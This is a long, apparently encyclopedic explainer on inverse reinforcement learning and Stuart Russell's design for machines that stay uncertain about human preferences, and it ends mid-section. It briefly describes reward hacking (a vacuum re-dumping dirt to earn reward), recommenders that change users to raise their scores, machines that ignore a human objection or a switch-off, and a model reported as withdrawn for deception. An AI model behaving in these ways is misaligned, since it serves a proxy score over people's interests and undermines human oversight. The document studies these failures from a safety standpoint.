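# Inverse reinforcement learning and machines that stay uncertain about what people want

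## What the approach proposes and the concepts it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which goals would explain an agent's behaviour. The goals are represented by a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that makes the sum of those numbers large, whereas IRL infers the reward function from the behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the idea in 1998, and since the mid-2010s he and his colleagues have made it part of a broader proposal about how to build AI. In that proposal, the machine's task is to satisfy a person's preferences rather than pursue a fixed objective it has been given. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats the person's behaviour as evidence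 about them.

### The problem of the fixed objective

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. In a talk partially transcribed in New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), he defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The designer supplies the objective, such as a score to raise or a penalty to keep low, and the machine chooses actions to achieve it.

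This makes it important to get the objective right. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with need to be certain that it is "the purpose which we really desire".

In a textbook example, a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for every gram of dirt it picks up. The robot gets the most reward by sucking up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and sucking it up again, all day long. It is working correctly, but the designer wanted a clean floor and rewarded something that usually, but not always, produces one. Rewarding the floor for being clean would close this loophole, but the new rule would still not cover making noise at night or sucking up an earring under the sofa, and the designer would have to think of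 each such omission in advance.

Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 about the same difficulty with self-driving cars. People say they want "collision avoidance", but a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid hitting something like a plastic bag.

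Recommendation software may be a more serious case. 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an interview with Russell, opens with a summary of his argument. Software that maximises viewing time can raise its score by finding videos that suit the viewer, or by changing the viewer into someone whose clicks are easier to predict, such as someone with stronger political opinions. The objective does not distinguish between the two. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it operated on YouTube is weaker, because the concrete case in Quanta Magazine's article is one researcher's account of her own recommendations.

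### Three principles

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for designing machines. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Such a machine has no interests of its own, not even in survival. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics told robots to protect their own existence, but Russell told 80,000 Hours that no such law is necessary, because the first principle already gives a machine that is useful to people a reason to stay in working order. Human preferences include long-run ones, such as not wanting to become helpless. A machine that served people well would therefore sometimes decline to help, much as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces.

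In his essay, Russell describes the first flaw in the naive use of IRL, which is that the machine adopts the person's reward function as its own. A machine that watches someone make coffee every morning, and infers that drinking coffee has a high reward, would then try to get coffee for itself. Russell considers this easy to fix. The machine's objective stays fixed at reward *for the person*, and only its estimate of that reward changes. In the talk, he distinguished two kinds of goal. Some, such as painting the wall or slowing climate change, leave everyone content no matter who achieves them. Others, such as drinking coffee or becoming ruler of the universe, are indexical, meaning that they belong to a particular individual. Russell worries that systems that learn by imitating people may pick up indexical goals, with results that get worse as the systems become more capable.

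The second principle is that the machine is "initially uncertain about what those preferences are", so it does not treat any formula as final. Russell gives the example of a person shouting that the machine is destroying the world. A machine with a fixed objective carries on, since the shout does not affect its score. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning do not even contain a representation of their objective. They were trained to do well by it but cannot check whether it was the right one. For a machine with a probability distribution over possible preferences, the shout is strong evidence that its current plan is bad. Under some conditions, this gives the machine a reason for deference, which means letting the person decide, including whether to switch it off.

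The third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, so designers do not write in a list of values by hand. Russell regards "putting in values" as a mistake to avoid. Gardels's essay *Human-Compatible AI*, in Noema Magazine, reprints the passage of the book where Russell says this in reply to critics, who have often asked whose values he intends to install. He uses "value" in the economist's sense, for how desirable someone finds anything "from pizza to paradise". The machine would learn a separate predictive model for each person on Earth and treat every model as uncertain and incomplete.

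Behaviour here includes commands and prohibitions. It also includes books, because the written record largely describes people doing things and other people objecting. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he sees two large difficulties. People act so irrationally that it could be very hard to reconstruct the preferences behind their actions. Preferences also change over a lifetime, and sometimes with a mood.

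### States, rewards and beliefs in a kitchen

To infer preferences from behaviour, the machine needs a description of the person's situation and an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. A person making a hot drink in the morning illustrates both.

The usual description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Most versions add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the kitchen, the kettle is either cold or hot, and the person can heat the water, make coffee, make tea or go without. Heating the water has a reward of −1 because it is a bother, and the old kettle works only nine times in ten. Coffee has a reward of 3, tea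 2 and going without 0, and any of these three ends the episode. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, such as heating the kettle if it is cold and making coffee if it is hot.

The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the value V of heating a cold kettle satisfies

V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × V)

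because nine times in ten the next step is coffee, and otherwise the kettle is still cold and the person tries again. The solution is V ≈ 1.57. That beats the 0 for going without, so the bother is worth it, although an observer who looked only at immediate rewards would find the first step hard to explain.

Rewards are usually much simpler to write down than values. In Russell's example, the reward in backgammon is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and 192, while the value of a mid-game position depends on every dice roll still to come. IRL looks for the reward function because a short rule can account for a long and complicated stretch of behaviour.

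Now suppose the machine does not know which drink the person prefers. The reward parameter θ stands for what it does not know. If θ = coffee, the rewards are the ones above; if θ = tea, the 3 and the 2 change places. The machine's belief is a probability distribution over θ, and before the first morning this belief, the prior, gives each possibility one half. Bayes' rule tells the machine how to revise it when the person acts:

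P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

The new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the person's action. The revised belief, called the posterior, serves as the prior for the next morning.

The rule needs a figure for P(action | θ), the chance that a coffee lover makes coffee. If people always took the best option, that chance would be 1, and a single cup would settle the question. But if the same person then made tea on Tuesday, neither hypothesis would allow for it, and the calculation would end in zero divided by zero. A common remedy is to assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

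P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, θ))

Here Q(s, a, θ) is the value of action a in state s to a person with parameter θ, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the machine learns nothing from watching. As β grows, the person comes closer to choosing perfectly.

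If β = 1, the kettle is hot and the only options are coffee and tea, a coffee lover makes coffee with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), about 0.73, and a tea lover does so with probability 0.27. Seeing the person make one cup of coffee therefore raises the machine's belief in θ = coffee from 0.5 to 0.73. Coffee on three mornings raises it to 0.95, while one coffee followed by one tea returns it to 0.5. With β = 3, a single coffee would raise it to 0.95. The machine's confidence therefore depends partly on how reliable it assumes the person is, and a wrong β is one form of misspecification, an error in the machine's model.

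Another form is a list of hypotheses that omits the true one, since Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list. Russell gave 80,000 Hours the example of someone who withdraws money from a cash dispenser, steps back and then does it again. An onlooker might suspect the person of trying to get round the withdrawal limit, until a camera comes into view and it turns out that the person is acting in a film. A machine whose list didn't include acting could have become confident in a false explanation.

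Uncertainty about θ changes what the machine should do only if the machine can get more evidence. Suppose it has to make the drink itself, considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and can learn nothing more. Coffee and tea are then each worth 2.5 to the person on average, and the machine loses nothing by treating 2.5 as the known reward. If it can first watch the person make one drink and then make the same one, the expected reward rises to 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 2, or about 2.73. A machine that had kept only the average of the two hypotheses could not get that increase. The new model therefore differs from the standard one mainly in that the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it works.

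### From 1998 to October 2026

Russell's 1998 paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the inverse problem, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. The link to controlling AI came later. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell was on sabbatical in Paris in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the metro, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. This left open how a machine would know what that was. A few months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he realised that a machine could learn this through some kind of inverse reinforcement learning.

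Plain IRL had a second flaw, harder to fix than the problem of the machine wanting coffee for itself. It assumes that the person simply acts while the machine watches. But a person who wants good help has a reason to teach the machine, by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is and telling it what to do about a pot left on the heat. The machine might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell reformulated the problem as a game in which the person and the machine both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an assistance game.

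Russell gave an interview in October 2026, shortly after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, he said that people imagine only one solution, a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, and that this is out of reach. He regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. He also objected to the idea that people can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

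Russell had held this view for years, although the headline makes it sound like a retreat. In the earlier essay he wrote that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty" about human values. In the talk that New Savanna transcribed, he said that aligning machine and person and then sending them off was never going to happen in practice, because in whole areas of life there is no behaviour to learn from and people do not know their own preferences. If he is right, a design that depends on exact knowledge of preferences will fail, which strengthens the case for one that can work under lasting uncertainty. He has not given up the third principle either. In *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, a collection of quotations, Buteau quotes him as saying on a podcast in September 2026 that by making choices "we are providing evidence about what we want the future to be like".

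Some researchers are much more hopeful about alignment and, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports, now think the field is most of the way to solving it. Russell wants proof of safety before release. In the October interview he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and called instead for compulsory state certification of models, like that for passenger aircraft, which need long testing and a safety certificate before they may fly.

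## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function

Russell's 1998 paper defined IRL as the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising. As restated in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the inputs are measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment.

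Two years later, Ng and Russell made this a precise problem about Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The machine is given every part of the process except the reward function. It is also given the person's behaviour, either as a complete policy or as trajectories, which record the states the person passed through and the actions they took. Ng and Russell assumed that the person behaves optimally, and they described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is large and always includes the function that gives zero reward everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. An IRL method therefore needs both a test of whether a reward function fits the behaviour and a rule for choosing among the many that pass.

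Engineers and economists had worked on the inverse problem earlier. In 1964 Rudolf Kálmán studied when a given controller of a linear system is optimal for some objective. Control theorists call this line of work inverse optimal control. In economics, Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and John Rust's 1987 work on sequences of choices led to the field of dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives typical examples, such as an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, or a health researcher who watches doctors choose treatments to learn how they weigh risk against benefit.

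Economists want the reward function mainly to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an example from Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest. The tax had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone could not show what a cut would do. Researchers estimated what car owners wanted, then computed how they would act under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

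The two fields use almost the same formula for noisily rational choice but give different reasons for it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the economists' version, in which the person always takes the best option but the observer cannot see part of each option's value. If the hidden parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look random to the observer and have probabilities proportional to exp(β × value). A small β means that the hidden parts vary a lot. If someone takes a slow road one day in five, they may be making a mistake on those days or running an errand that the data do not record. The formula fits both explanations equally well, but a helpful machine should correct only the mistakes.

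A small example is useful for comparing the methods. A driver can take a toll road to work in 30 minutes or a free road in 40, and takes the free one. The machine assumes that the reward of a trip is

θ_minutes × minutes + θ_toll × number of tolls

and has to find the two weights, which together make up θ.

### Linear constraints

Ng and Russell's method turns "the person's policy is optimal" into a list of inequalities. Suppose there are m states, and let r be the list of their unknown rewards. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person follows the observed policy. The values v of the states then satisfy v = r + γP*v. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Now let P_a be the corresponding table for someone who takes action a instead. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

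(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

r is the only unknown here, and it appears without squares or products, so each row is a linear inequality. The driver's is 40θ_minutes ≥ 30θ_minutes + θ_toll, which simplifies to θ_toll ≤ 10θ_minutes. The toll must bother the driver at least as much as ten extra minutes do. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.1, the toll could lower it by 1, 2 or 500.

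To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell look for the reward function that maximises the gap between the value of the person's action and the value of the next-best action, summed over all states. They cap the size of each reward to keep the total finite, and they subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards to favour functions that are zero in most states. The resulting problem is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably, and it returns a single reward function.

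This rule is a heuristic, and it can go badly wrong when there is little data. If each of the driver's weights may lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the gap 10θ_minutes − θ_toll is largest when θ_minutes = 1 and θ_toll = −1. These weights describe a driver who dislikes tolls and enjoys longer trips. The designer can rule this out by requiring θ_minutes to be negative, but then part of the reward function comes from the designer rather than from the driver's choices.

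The method works well on small problems with complete data. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, tested it on a grid of 16 by 16 squares in which one move in ten went in a random direction. Their program recovered a reward function in 1.65 seconds. The best policy under that function matched the true policy in 94% of squares. The cosine similarity between the recovered rewards and the true ones was 0.85, where a random guess would score about 0.

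Inconsistent behaviour causes more trouble. If the driver takes the free road on Monday and the toll road on Tuesday, both roads have to be optimal, so the weights must make the driver exactly indifferent between them. In larger problems, the only reward function that fits may be one that is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem in experiments where an animal or a person pursues several subgoals in turn. They split the record wherever the subgoal changes and infer a separate reward function for each segment.

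### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers who doubted that they could write down a reward function for driving well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set out to make a machine perform as well as the person without necessarily finding the person's reward function. They describe each state s by a list of features φ(s), such as which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit something, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features that it leads to on average:

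μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The value of the policy is then θ · μ(π). If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value under every θ. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε, provided the weights are not too large. The machine can therefore do well under the person's reward function without identifying it, as long as it matches the person's feature expectations.

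The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Estimate the person's feature expectations from the demonstrations, pick any policy to start with, and compute the feature expectations of that policy.
2. Find the θ under which the person's behaviour beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for that θ, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

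Suppose the free road takes 40 minutes, and the toll road takes 30 minutes and has one toll. A driver who took the free road on eight days out of ten averaged 38 minutes and 0.2 tolls a day. A machine that takes the free road with probability 0.8 matches both averages, so its choices are as good as the driver's whatever the driver thinks of tolls, though matching the averages does not show whether the driver dislikes them.

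Feature matching thus avoids choosing among rewards. It returns several policies, each optimal for some θ the algorithm tried, and the designer picks one by inspection or has the machine mix them at random. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only a little faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

They tried the method in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds the machine could imitate every style. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and 0.234 for the nasty one. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, it was 0.009, which suggests a mild preference for collisions. That is harmless for imitation,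 but the weight would be a poor guide to what that driver wanted.

### Maximum entropy

Many patterns of behaviour can share the same feature totals. Suppose a third road takes 38 minutes and charges a fifth of the toll. A machine that took it every day would match the driver's averages exactly, although the driver has never used it.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this with a principle from statistical physics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed features, they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. It favours some paths over others only as far as the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

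P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f is the list of feature totals along the path and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. For the three roads, the result is about 50% for the free road, 38% for the partly tolled road and 12% for the toll road. The prediction for the partly tolled road depends only on its minutes and its toll. If the driver keeps avoiding it, the list of features has left something out.

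To find θ, the program makes the observed paths as probable as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is simply

observed feature totals − feature totals the current θ predicts.

In each round, the program starts with the current weights θ and works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all routes onward from each junction. These sums give the probability of each turn. The program then works forwards from the starting point to calculate how often a driver with those probabilities would use each road, compares the resulting features with the observed ones, and adjusts the weights. If each action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

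The method describes behaviour as a distribution over paths and returns one θ, but several values of θ may produce the same distribution. With only the original two roads and an 80–20 split, any weights that satisfy 10θ_minutes − θ_toll = ln 4, or about 1.39, fit equally well. If θ_minutes is −0.1, θ_toll is −2.39; if θ_minutes is −0.2, θ_toll is −3.39. A search that starts from zero weights and follows the slope makes θ_minutes slightly positive, which implies that the driver slightly enjoys being on the road, much as the linear program did. Watching the same driver choose the shorter of two free roads would rule that out, which is one reason Russell's definition includes "a variety of circumstances".

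Ziebart's team collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the route their model made most probable shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by estimated travel time. The model's route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. The improvement is moderate, perhaps because taxi drivers mostly want to save time.

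The 2008 formula is only approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes. According to Rawat and Rust, it then partly treats luck as choice, which makes the modelled person too fond of risk. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this by measuring only the randomness of the person's decisions. The corrected model is nearly the same as the one economists already used.

### A distribution over rewards

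Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method does not have to pick a winner. It starts from a prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule, using noisily rational choice for the probability of each action:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

Suppose that each minute of driving lowers the driver's reward by 0.1 and that the machine considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the driver cares only about time, and the toll road has a value of −3 and the free road −4. Under the second, the driver also dislikes tolls, each of which lowers the reward by 2, and the values are −5 and −4. The machine uses β = 1 and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half.

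A driver who cares only about time takes the free road with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), about 0.27. A driver who dislikes tolls takes it with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴), about 0.73. Each trip on the free road multiplies the odds that the driver dislikes tolls by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72. The probability that the driver dislikes tolls rises from 50% to 73% after one such trip, 88% after two and 95% after three.

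The output is a distribution over reward functions, so hypotheses that fit equally well keep the relative probabilities that the prior gave them. The prior thus plays the role that the margin and the penalty played in the linear program. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems, such as one under which most states probably have almost no reward, or one for planning tasks in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. If the person's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero and corresponds to the penalty term.

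A machine that expects no more evidence can act on the average reward function, as in the example of the two drinks. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this holds in general. After one trip on the free road, the average value of the toll road is 0.73 × (−5) + 0.27 × (−3), or about −4.46. The value of the free road is −4, so a machine that plans the next trip should choose the free road.

Real problems have far too many possible reward functions to list. The researchers' algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples them by a random walk:

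1. Start at some reward function and compute its best policy.
2. Propose a small change to the rewards, and check whether the policy is still the best one.
3. If it is not, repair the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Accept or reject the change at random, with odds that depend on how probable the new rewards are compared with the old ones, and return to step 2.

Over a long walk, the time spent at each reward function approximates its posterior probability. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated people in these tests were imperfect learners, which violated the linear program's assumptions. The researchers also proved that the walk converges quickly if the possible rewards shrink as the number of states grows. They regard this as a harmless change of scale, but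 with β fixed, smaller rewards also make the modeled person choose more randomly. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still used PolicyWalk as a baseline for a newer sampler.

Ziebart and colleagues pointed out a flaw in scoring each action separately. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same turn. At the first junction the two turns look equally good, so an action-by-action model gives each a 50% probability, and the two routes that share a turn end up with 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives every route a one-third probability. The difference was small on the taxi data, where the action-by-action model matched 77.3% of the distance and the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8%.

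### Why planning makes the search expensive

To test a candidate θ, the machine has to work out how a person with that θ would behave, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Feature matching solves one such problem in every round, maximum entropy solves one each time it adjusts the weights, and Bayesian sampling has to check or repair a policy at every step. Ng and Russell's linear program doesn't need to compute a policy because it starts from the person's complete policy, but that is rarely available.

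The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states. Rawat and Rust put the work for one sweep of the simplest planning algorithm at roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless the problem has special structure. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, and with twenty positions per joint it has 64 million. An IRL program may need hundreds of sweeps for each θ and may try thousands of values of θ.

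In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller estimated directly from the data how often people choose each action in each state, then used those frequencies to calculate the future part of the value once, at the start. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the search for the weights then needs no further planning. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the rewards.

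Deep learning researchers mostly avoid full planning by alternating between improving the reward function and improving the policy. In guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, a neural network represents the reward function. The program trains the policy for only a few steps after each change to the reward function. Since the policy is never quite optimal, the program reweights the sampled trajectories to correct for the difference.

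Adversarial methods turn the alternation into a contest. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in the same year, a classifier D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the person and not from the machine. The machine's policy π then learns to produce behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the person's:

min over π, max over D of: E_person[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

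H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The method needs samples of behaviour, but it doesn't need a table of transition probabilities or a complete solution to the planning problem. When training succeeds, however, the classifier can no longer tell the person's behaviour from the policy's and outputs one half for every input, so it no longer contains a useful reward function. Even before then, its output mixes what the person wants with how this particular environment works.

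Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2018 with adversarial IRL. Their classifier uses the expression g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state. The function g is meant to represent the reward, and h to absorb the part that depends on the environment. Rawat and Rust report that when the team disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant, the policy from Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, but an ant retrained with Fu's reward function learned a new way to crawl. The proof that g recovers the true reward up to a constant assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that rewards depend only on the state. Both assumptions may fail for a toll-averse driver in unpredictable traffic.

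### Learning the reward or copying the behaviour

A machine could also skip rewards and copy what the person does. In behaviour cloning, a program learns from the demonstrations which action goes with each state, as an image classifier learns which label goes with each picture. This needs no planning and no model of the environment.

Errors can build up when a machine only copies a person's actions. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a task that takes T steps. A mistake can take it into a state the person never visited, where it has no example to follow, and it may do badly for the rest of the task. About εT mistakes can each lead to up to T bad steps, so the worst-case loss is proportional to εT². A machine that knows the reward function can plan its way back from an unfamiliar state. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, their method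 came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, while simple copying needed far more.

The other advantage appears when circumstances change. If the authorities abolish the toll, a machine that merely copies the driver still recommends the free road, because the driver took it in every example. A machine that has learned θ_minutes = −0.1 and θ_toll = −2 now scores the former toll road at −3 and the other road at −4, so it recommends the former toll road. The learned reward function carries over to new situations only if it captures the driver's actual reasons. If the driver had been choosing the free road for its view of the river, the switch would be wrong.

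### Routes, robots and readers

The largest published application is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model of the world's roads with 200 million states, trained on 110 million routes. To limit the computation needed for planning, the researchers model drivers as noisily rational for only the next few steps and assume that they take the best route after that. With a limit of zero steps, the algorithm becomes a margin method in the tradition of Ng and Russell, with one step it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's model, and with no limit it becomes maximum entropy. A limit of ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way too, considering many options nearby and only a rough route beyond.

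Training the final model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many GPUs. The researchers counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For cars, the share of correct routes rose from about 43% with Google's hand-tuned rules to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The gain was 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, though the researchers had data for these only in some regions.

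Most of that gain came from flexible reward functions, and the choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. In the nine cities used for comparison, a reward function with a modest number of weighted features raised exact matches for cars from 42.7% to 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate reward for every road segment raised the figure to 50.3%. With the same reward function, maximum entropy reached 50.1% and the Bayesian-style model 49.9%.

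Learning a reward for every road segment can also produce rewards that do not reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This improved the recommendations, but the reward made up for the map error and did not reflect a preference for the gate. The researchers acknowledge that their model will inevitably learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

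Newer work in robotics aims to use few demonstrations. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) applies IRL to a real robot arm that has to place a mug on a plate. A person steered the arm by keyboard through 15 demonstrations, totaling 1,802 recorded steps, and the positions of the mug and plate changed between attempts. A competing reinforcement learning method in the same experiment required an operator to enter the reward by hand during training, which is the kind of work IRL is meant to avoid.

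With so few examples, a robot may learn a reward based on the wrong feature of a scene. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Masked IRL that adds a spoken or written instruction to the demonstrations. A language model uses the instruction to identify which parts of the scene matter, so that the robot can ignore coincidental patterns in the rest. The survey also covers work in which a person could give only restricted demonstrations. The robot learned a reward for progress towards the goal and outperformed the demonstrations, which it could not have done by copying alone.

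Language models can also write the reward function. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose reward functions as short computer programs, test them against demonstrations and improve the best ones over many generations. They tried this on simulated robots, a grid world with instructions, and tasks on Android phones, and report accurate rewards that led to strong policies. A person can read such a program and look for mistakes, which is hardly possible with the 360 million numbers in Google's model.

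A system can learn what people want and use that knowledge for someone else's benefit. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study that applied adversarial IRL to readers of serial fiction and included the chapter text in the state. The study estimated how readers weigh the price of the next episode against the pleasure of continuing, then used the estimates to compare pricing schemes. Revenue was higher when the publisher gave away weaker episodes and put paywalls at the most gripping ones. This is the same inference as in Russell's proposal, but used to serve the publisher's objective.

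### Language models as learners

Researchers have also begun to use IRL to train language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the demonstrations are answers people wrote. Developers usually get a reward function for these models by having people compare answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that comparisons can be noisy and expensive, and that demonstrations sometimes contain more information, especially for personal or open-ended tasks. It reviews methods that learn the reward function from demonstrations alone.

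*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such method. The program trains a reward function to score the human answers above the ones the model has just written, then trains the model to write answers that score better, and repeats the two steps. This is the same adversarial contest, applied to text instead of movements. The expected benefit over copying is that the model also learns from its own answers, including ones unlike anything in the examples.

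The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each token of the human answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions and without discounting, this objective, which looks like pure behaviour cloning, is equivalent to that of an existing IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning. A model trained only to copy therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. The researchers extract these rewards by comparing the model with a baseline, then use them for further training by reinforcement learning, with no new human data. Copying and IRL are thus closer for text than for driving, partly because a language model's action has a fully predictable result, which is the same text with one more token at the end.

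## Learning from comparisons, corrections and instructions

The methods described so far learn from demonstrations, in which a person does the task and the machine observes. People also give other evidence about what they want, some of which takes less skill to provide. A passenger who cannot drive can still say which of two rides was more comfortable, or ask the driver to slow down.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common scheme for reading such evidence. The machine treats every signal as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. The designer has to supply the set of options and a grounding, which is a rule that translates each option into something the machine could do. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores the machine's behaviour and cannot directly score a sentence or a push. The probability that the person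 picks option c is then

P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(ψ(c), θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′), θ))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for, r is the total reward of that behaviour, and the sum runs over every option c′. If an option stands for several behaviours, the machine uses their average reward. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over θ, as in Bayesian IRL. With a very large β, the formula reduces to the requirement that the chosen option be at least as good as every other, which is how Ng and Russell treated behaviour. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and each one stands for itself.

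### Corrections and instructions

Suppose a machine is carrying a cup of coffee across a rug to a table, and a person pushes its arm aside so that the cup travels over bare floor. The options are all the pushes the person could have given, including no push at all. A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the machine has to work out what it implies for the rest of the path. The grounding does this by keeping the path's start and end fixed and smoothly bending the rest to pass through the arm's new position.

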